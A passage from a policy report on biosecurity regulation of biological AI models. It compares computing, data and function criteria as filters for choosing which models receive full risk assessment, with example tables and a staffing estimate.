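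Avoiding a computing threshold is probably more harmful than avoiding a data rule. A developer can stay under a computing threshold by training more efficiently and still produce an equally dangerous model. Leaving out restricted measurements to avoid a data rule would probably make the model less dangerous, which is the purpose of the rule.

For that reason, data levels are the best of the four for setting access directly, at least for the small group of models built on new measurements of dangerous viruses. They also apply before anyone has trained a model or downloaded its weights. But they can't be the only rule while it is unclear how much a model can learn from unrestricted data.

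None of the four takes much account of benefit, so a rule that decides access automatically will get some decisions badly wrong.

### Using a proxy to choose which models to assess

A proxy can be much more useful if it is used only to choose which models get a full assessment. If the proxy flags a harmless model, an assessor spends a couple of weeks reviewing it, and its users lose access only briefly, if at all. Assessors can also consider the model's benefits, which the proxy doesn't measure.

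*AI and biosecurity* (2024), an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, combines computing power and data as proxies. It suggested that regulation should initially cover models trained with very large computing power on very large amounts of biological data, and models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that are not widely available. Using both criteria would cover small specialised models that a computing threshold alone would miss, as well as large general models that a data test alone would miss but that might learn dangerous traits from unrestricted data.

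Its example of very large computing power was 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times what the largest biology-specific models have used. At that threshold, only the data condition would currently catch any of these models. A filter for biological models would need a computing threshold closer to 10²³ operations. A third question, about what the model is for, would catch some models that the other two tests miss.

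| Model | More than 10²³ operations? | Sensitive pathogen data? | Worrying function? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WashStable | No | No | No | Release without a full assessment |
| RFdiffusion | No | No | Only if the list includes general protein design | Depends on the list |
| ESM3, largest version | Yes | No | Possibly | Full assessment |
| Gene-therapy virus designer | Probably not | Probably | Yes, immune evasion | Full assessment |
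| Model trained on new measurements of dangerous viruses | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Full assessment |

Most developers could answer these questions in an hour. Funders could ask about data and computing power before awarding a grant, and journals or platforms could check the answers before release. The answers would also be easier to verify than a developer's own estimate of risk.

To see how much assessment time a filter might save, suppose that developers release 800 models a year, that 16 of them are dangerous enough to restrict, and that a full assessment takes two weeks and is always correct.

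| Which models get a full assessment | Models assessed | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those above the computing threshold | 20 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Those trained on sensitive data | 40 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Those that meet any of the three conditions | 120 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 800 | 16 | 0 | 35 |

With all three conditions, five assessors would find 14 of the 16 dangerous models, but would spend most of their time examining 106 harmless ones. If the same conditions determined access directly, users of all 106 would face restrictions with no safety benefit. A filter can therefore be much broader than an access rule. It is better to examine ten harmless models than to let one dangerous model through, because open release is permanent.

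A filter can also cover data that are already public, which the Biosecurity Data Levels leave out. For example, a model built with old, public measurements of a dangerous virus can still be sent for assessment.

The filter would still miss models whose danger comes from something its questions don't cover. Random checks on the models that passed would find some of these, and assessors could then add questions to catch others like them. Until then, whether a model like RFdiffusion was assessed would depend on how the list of worrying functions was worded. Including all protein design would send one of the largest categories of biological AI models for assessment, though most of them are harmless. If the list left protein design out, the filter would let through a new protein design model even if it were far more capable than those people can already download.
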